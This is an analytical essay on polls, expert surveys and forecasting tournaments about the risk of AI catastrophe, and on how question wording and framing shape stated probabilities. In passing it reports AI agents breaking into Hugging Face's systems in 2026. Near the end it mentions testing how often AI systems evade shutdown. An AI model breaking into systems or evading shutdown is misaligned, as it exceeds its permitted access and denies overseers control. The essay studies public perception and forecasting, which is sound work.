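Yudkowsky ended his chapter by warning that any true but uncomfortable idea will "seem to match the pattern of at least one psychological error". He argued that anyone who accuses an opponent of bias should therefore first show that the opponent has the facts wrong, because the psychology does not matter if there are no factual errors. In his example, a critic may call a novel about an asteroid strike a symptom of its author's fear of modern life, but someone has to study astronomy to find the yearly probability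 of a strike.

He thought some accusations are harder to abuse than others. A critic who alleges the conjunction fallacy naturally lists the details that make the story improbable, which both sides can then argue about, whereas a charge of denial or status anxiety doesn't lead to such a list.

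## What people believe about AI catastrophe

Both sides in these arguments assume they know how worried the public is. In several polls in the autumn of 2026, a large minority of Americans said the danger of AI catastrophe was high. If the biases in Yudkowsky's chapter made people underestimate that danger, most people should call it very unlikely.

### How likely people think it is

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate one. The majority in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) includes the people who chose "moderate", and the other two groups total 37%.

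If the 17% who answered "almost certainly" meant a probability of at least 90%, the average across the whole sample must be at least 0.17 × 90%, or about 15%, even if everyone else put the chance at zero. But some of them may have picked the strongest answer to show that they dislike AI or distrust the companies that make it, which political scientists call expressive responding.

A month later, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33% saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing economic inequality (54%). This order is sensible, since AI is far more likely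 to hack a secure system than to cause human extinction. But, as with other dreaded hazards, people who call the risk high may not think the event is likely.

In an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults in early November, 59% said that fears of AI escaping human control were justified and 31% said they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Losing control of AI need not involve anyone's death. Older people were more likely to call the fears justified, with 68% of those over 60 doing so compared with 49% of those under 30.

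Someone who puts the chance at 2% could call those fears either justified or exaggerated without contradiction. The same person could answer either "realistic" or "unrealistic" to YouGov's British survey question, *the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life* (2026). These polls show that many people don't dismiss the idea. They can't show whether people's probabilities are too low, because nobody had to give one, and even if they had, there is no base rate to compare it with.

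### How much they worry

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The words "could potentially" make this easy to agree with. A person who thinks the chance is 1% can be very concerned, and arguably should be.

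When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people misusing it.

Americans' concern about extinction from AI fell between April 2023 and late 2024, before it rose. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose one of the top two answers. When YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question that November, the share was 43%. In a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults with nearly identical wording, it was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* AI systems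 improved a great deal over those 20 months, so public concern did not simply track their capabilities.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

Much of this concern may arise only when a pollster asks about it. In the same month as the first YouGov survey, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults and estimated that 72% worried about AI little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. YouGov had asked specifically how people felt about the end of the human race, which someone can sincerely call concerning but rarely think about.

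### Whether they would put it first

Large majorities want the government to act. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Fewer people support more drastic proposals. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop it altogether, partly because most thought America had to stay ahead of China.

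But people can call many problems priorities without choosing between them. About eight in ten also told AP-NORC that protecting American workers was a priority. When Coleman and colleagues had Americans rank eight issues, human extinction came sixth.

Chapman University in California surveys Americans' fears every year, which gives a rough ranking. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI entered the top ten for the first time, with fear of it harming politics in third place and the economy in seventh. This doesn't show that fear of AI has grown, because Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports that the researchers had never before asked specifically about AI. About half of the 1,221 participants feared each of the two harms, compared with 61% who feared corrupt officials.

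The other AI fears Marketplace mentions are about the environment, work and personal relationships. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. So public support for controlling AI may come more from worries about jobs and politics than from fear of extinction. A poll result such as "eight in ten want AI under human control" is therefore weak evidence that people prioritize preventing a catastrophe.

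### What a stated probability means

Asking for a percentage is an imperfect way to separate likelihood from worry, because many people who write "50%" don't mean that an event is as likely as not. Fischhoff and the psychologist Wändi Bruine de Bruin found unusually many answers of exactly 50% when people could write any number. They traced the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use when they have no idea. Giving people a printed scale of probabilities reduced the excess.

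A few such answers can distort an average badly. If 20% of people write 50% because they don't know, and the other 80% give answers that average 5%, the overall average is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%

which is nearly three times the average among people who had a view. The median is less sensitive to this, and so is a better summary when a survey has to use percentages.

People also prefer round numbers, and 1% is the smallest round number that most would think of writing. Suppose 1,000 people all think extinction has a one in a million chance. If 100 of them round up to 1% and the rest write 0, the average answer is 0.1%, a thousand times higher than what each of them believes.

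The Forecasting Research Institute tested how much people's estimates of the chance of extinction depend on how the question is presented. It asked some members of the public in the usual way, and gave others a set of familiar small risks for comparison. The second group's estimates were orders of magnitude lower.

This result makes it hard to quote a figure for what the public believes. The lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. The list of small risks gave people a better idea of what small probabilities look like, but it also suggested that the right answer was small, much as the wheel of fortune influenced guesses about the United Nations. People who had seen a list of likely disasters might have given higher estimates. Most people probably have no settled probability for extinction, and produce one from whatever the researcher shows them. The same doubt applies to the median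 of 12% that Coleman and colleagues found for extinction from any cause.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI and finds that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. In a recent Pew survey, 37% chose the middle answer, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so they reliably show which view is more common, but not by how much.

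### Headlines, a public talk and the end of the world

Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties, because people who answer the same question after seeing different material should differ only in what they have seen. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method in 2025 to test the common complaint that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already doing. In three experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

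Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. This counts against the "finite pool of worry" idea that Agar and Vilaça borrowed from Elke Weber, at least within the topic of AI. It doesn't show what happens when newspapers run such stories for months, or whether politicians, who have limited time, neglect one problem for another. The rise in concern also shows that people were not so set against the idea of AI catastrophe that they ignored the headlines.

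A longer warning can apparently shift people's views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs an institute that campaigns against building superhuman AI and co-wrote a book on the subject with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. People estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to stop them. The median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

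That rise in the median exaggerates the change in people's answers. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range, so the smallest possible rise from 50% was 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer twice.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
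|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their answers the most, which fits the idea that most people have no settled view. The bottom row is weak evidence that expertise makes people sceptical, because the apparent effect comes from two people who lowered their answers.

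The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and already put the risk at ten times the usual figure from AI researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and add that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even when answering anonymously. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk. It shows that an hour of argument can persuade some interested newcomers, whereas the children who learned how a juicer works still didn't believe in cauliflower juice. But it provides very little evidence about the public, so the 70% doesn't belong in any list of what people think.

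Some people would give a high probability to almost any end of the world. A 2026 study of such beliefs in North America, by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues, distinguished how near people thought the end was, whether they expected humans or God to cause it, how much control they thought they had over it, and whether they saw it as good or bad. These beliefs predicted how people judged other global dangers and what they were willing to do about them. In an earlier YouGov poll, one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine listed causes of extinction, including an alien invasion, which gives some idea of how common a general expectation of doom might be. People with this expectation will raise the figures for AI even if they have no view about AI itself. Pollsters could correct for this by asking the same people about several causes and reporting how AI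 compares with the rest.

### Before and after the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other break-ins became public around the same time. People who judge risk by the examples that come to mind now had some to recall. Before these break-ins, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried, in a discussion of a voter poll published by The Argument, that only a crisis would make the public care about AI.

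In the cleanest comparison, opinion barely changed. Quinnipiac asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed from March. But an agent that breaks into a technology company doesn't harm most people's daily lives, so this may have been the wrong question to detect an effect on opinion.

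Questions about loss of control changed too much between polls to be comparable. In a Fox News survey of 1,004 registered voters from 28 February to 2 March, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Concern seems to have risen by 21 points if we compare this with the 73% who were very or somewhat concerned in Quinnipiac's September poll, but to have fallen by 14 points if we count only the 38% who were very concerned. Fox News reported no "somewhat" category, so people with moderate concern had to choose a stronger or weaker answer. Fox News also asked registered voters about control, whereas Quinnipiac asked all adults about survival.

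YouGov worded its question about the end of the human race the same way in 2023 and 2026, but three years of other news separate the two polls. Availability also explains the pattern poorly, because liberals and conservatives could both read about Hugging Face, yet only liberals became more concerned. Party loyalty is a plausible reason, because President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, and in the ABC News survey 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But CBS News found in the same autumn that views of AI did not closely follow party, so this explanation may hold for only some questions.

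October's survey figures were 73% for hacking and 33% for extinction. We would expect this gap if the Hugging Face break-ins had only made people expect more break-ins. We would also expect it if nobody had heard of them, because hacking is more likely than extinction. Only a survey from before July that asked the same two questions could show which explanation is right.

People may also draw a narrow lesson from an incident because they notice only part of it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans short stories about a fictional chatbot that goes wrong. Participants readily recognised failures visible in the chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed those that began with its developers' choices. The stories were not about extinction. Still, worries about AI catastrophe are mostly about training,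 and people who see an agent's break-in do not see the training that led the agent to attempt it.

Even a clear rise in concern would be hard to attribute to the break-ins, because so much else was happening. The Politico poll took place while current and former employees of Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, were warning that AI could kill everyone, and its chief executive was calling for slower development. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also linked its findings to that week's warnings. People who become more worried after such a week may be remembering an incident, or they may be trusting someone who knows the technology, and such trust isn't a bias. Polls from December onwards will be even harder to interpret. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Anthropic had announced a halt to developing its most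 advanced models, and that air travel, banking and email had been disrupted in the preceding weeks.

### Researchers and forecasters

People who know more about AI mostly don't give higher probabilities of AI catastrophe than the public does, which suggests that the public doesn't underestimate the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 gave a probability for the question that Kestin and Soares later adapted, without the assumption about outside interference. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. That mean is close to the 15% minimum implied by a literal reading of the Politico poll.

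Wording affected the researchers' answers too. Others in the same survey answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, higher than for the broader question. Because loss of control is only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe, the pattern resembles the one for Linda the bank teller, although different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers.

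In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants, both specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events). They spent several months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to persuade one another. Despite rewards for doing this well, they hardly changed one another's minds. At the end, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% to human extinction from AI by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

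In a follow-up published in 2024, the Institute looked for the reason by having 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their disagreement for eight weeks. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they began, with the worried group giving a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%. They understood each other's arguments and mostly agreed about what would happen in the next few years. Their estimates were also closer for the next thousand years, over which the worried group saw about a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics about 30%. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive more slowly and people to adapt as it did. They also wanted much stronger evidence before accepting that something so unusual would happen this century, which is a more defensible version of the absurdity heuristic.

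These were small groups of volunteers, and the Institute picked the 22 for their opposing views, so their medians don't represent specialists or forecasters in general. The failure to agree is more informative, because it makes it less plausible that the two sides disagreed simply because they didn't know each other's case or hadn't spent enough time on the subject.

### What the forecasters got wrong

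By 2025 some of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated progress in AI. For example, the specialists gave an average probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. On the logarithmic score, the specialists got about −3.5 bits and the superforecasters about −5.4, while a forecast of 50% would have scored −1. The two groups did about equally well across all the settled questions, which also covered subjects other than AI.

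It is natural to conclude that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction too. Whether this follows depends on why their estimates were low. Let *A* mean that people build AI powerful enough to cause extinction by 2100, and *X* that it does so. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*X* given *A*)

Two imaginary sceptics can reach the superforecasters' 0.38% by different routes.

| | *P*(*A*) | *P*(*X* given *A*) | *P*(*X*) |
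|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI will become powerful | 10% | 3.8% | 0.38% |
| Doubts that powerful AI will be deadly | 95% | 0.4% | 0.38% |

Suppose rapid progress convinces both sceptics that powerful AI is certain to arrive. The first sceptic's estimate rises from 0.38% to 3.8%, above the specialists' 3%, while the second's rises only to 0.4%. The Olympiad result therefore casts serious doubt on the first sceptic's estimate but hardly affects the second's. The follow-up suggests that superforecasters had both kinds of doubt, so they should probably raise their estimates somewhat in light of their record, but the record alone isn't enough to calculate by how much.

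Progress can also raise or lower the second factor. If AI becomes powerful sooner than expected, people have less time to learn how to control it, which makes extinction more likely. If systems grow much more capable and still mostly do as their users ask, that is some evidence that capable systems are easier to control than the worried group feared. Several missed forecasts about AI may also come from a single mistake, since someone who expected slow progress would have been wrong about mathematics, coding and general knowledge at once.

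The Institute found no clear relationship between how accurate participants' short-term forecasts were and how probable they thought extinction was. Forecasts about controlling AI would be more useful than further forecasts about mathematics. For instance, both groups could predict how often the next generation of systems will evade a shutdown in tests, and say beforehand how much each result would change their estimates of extinction.
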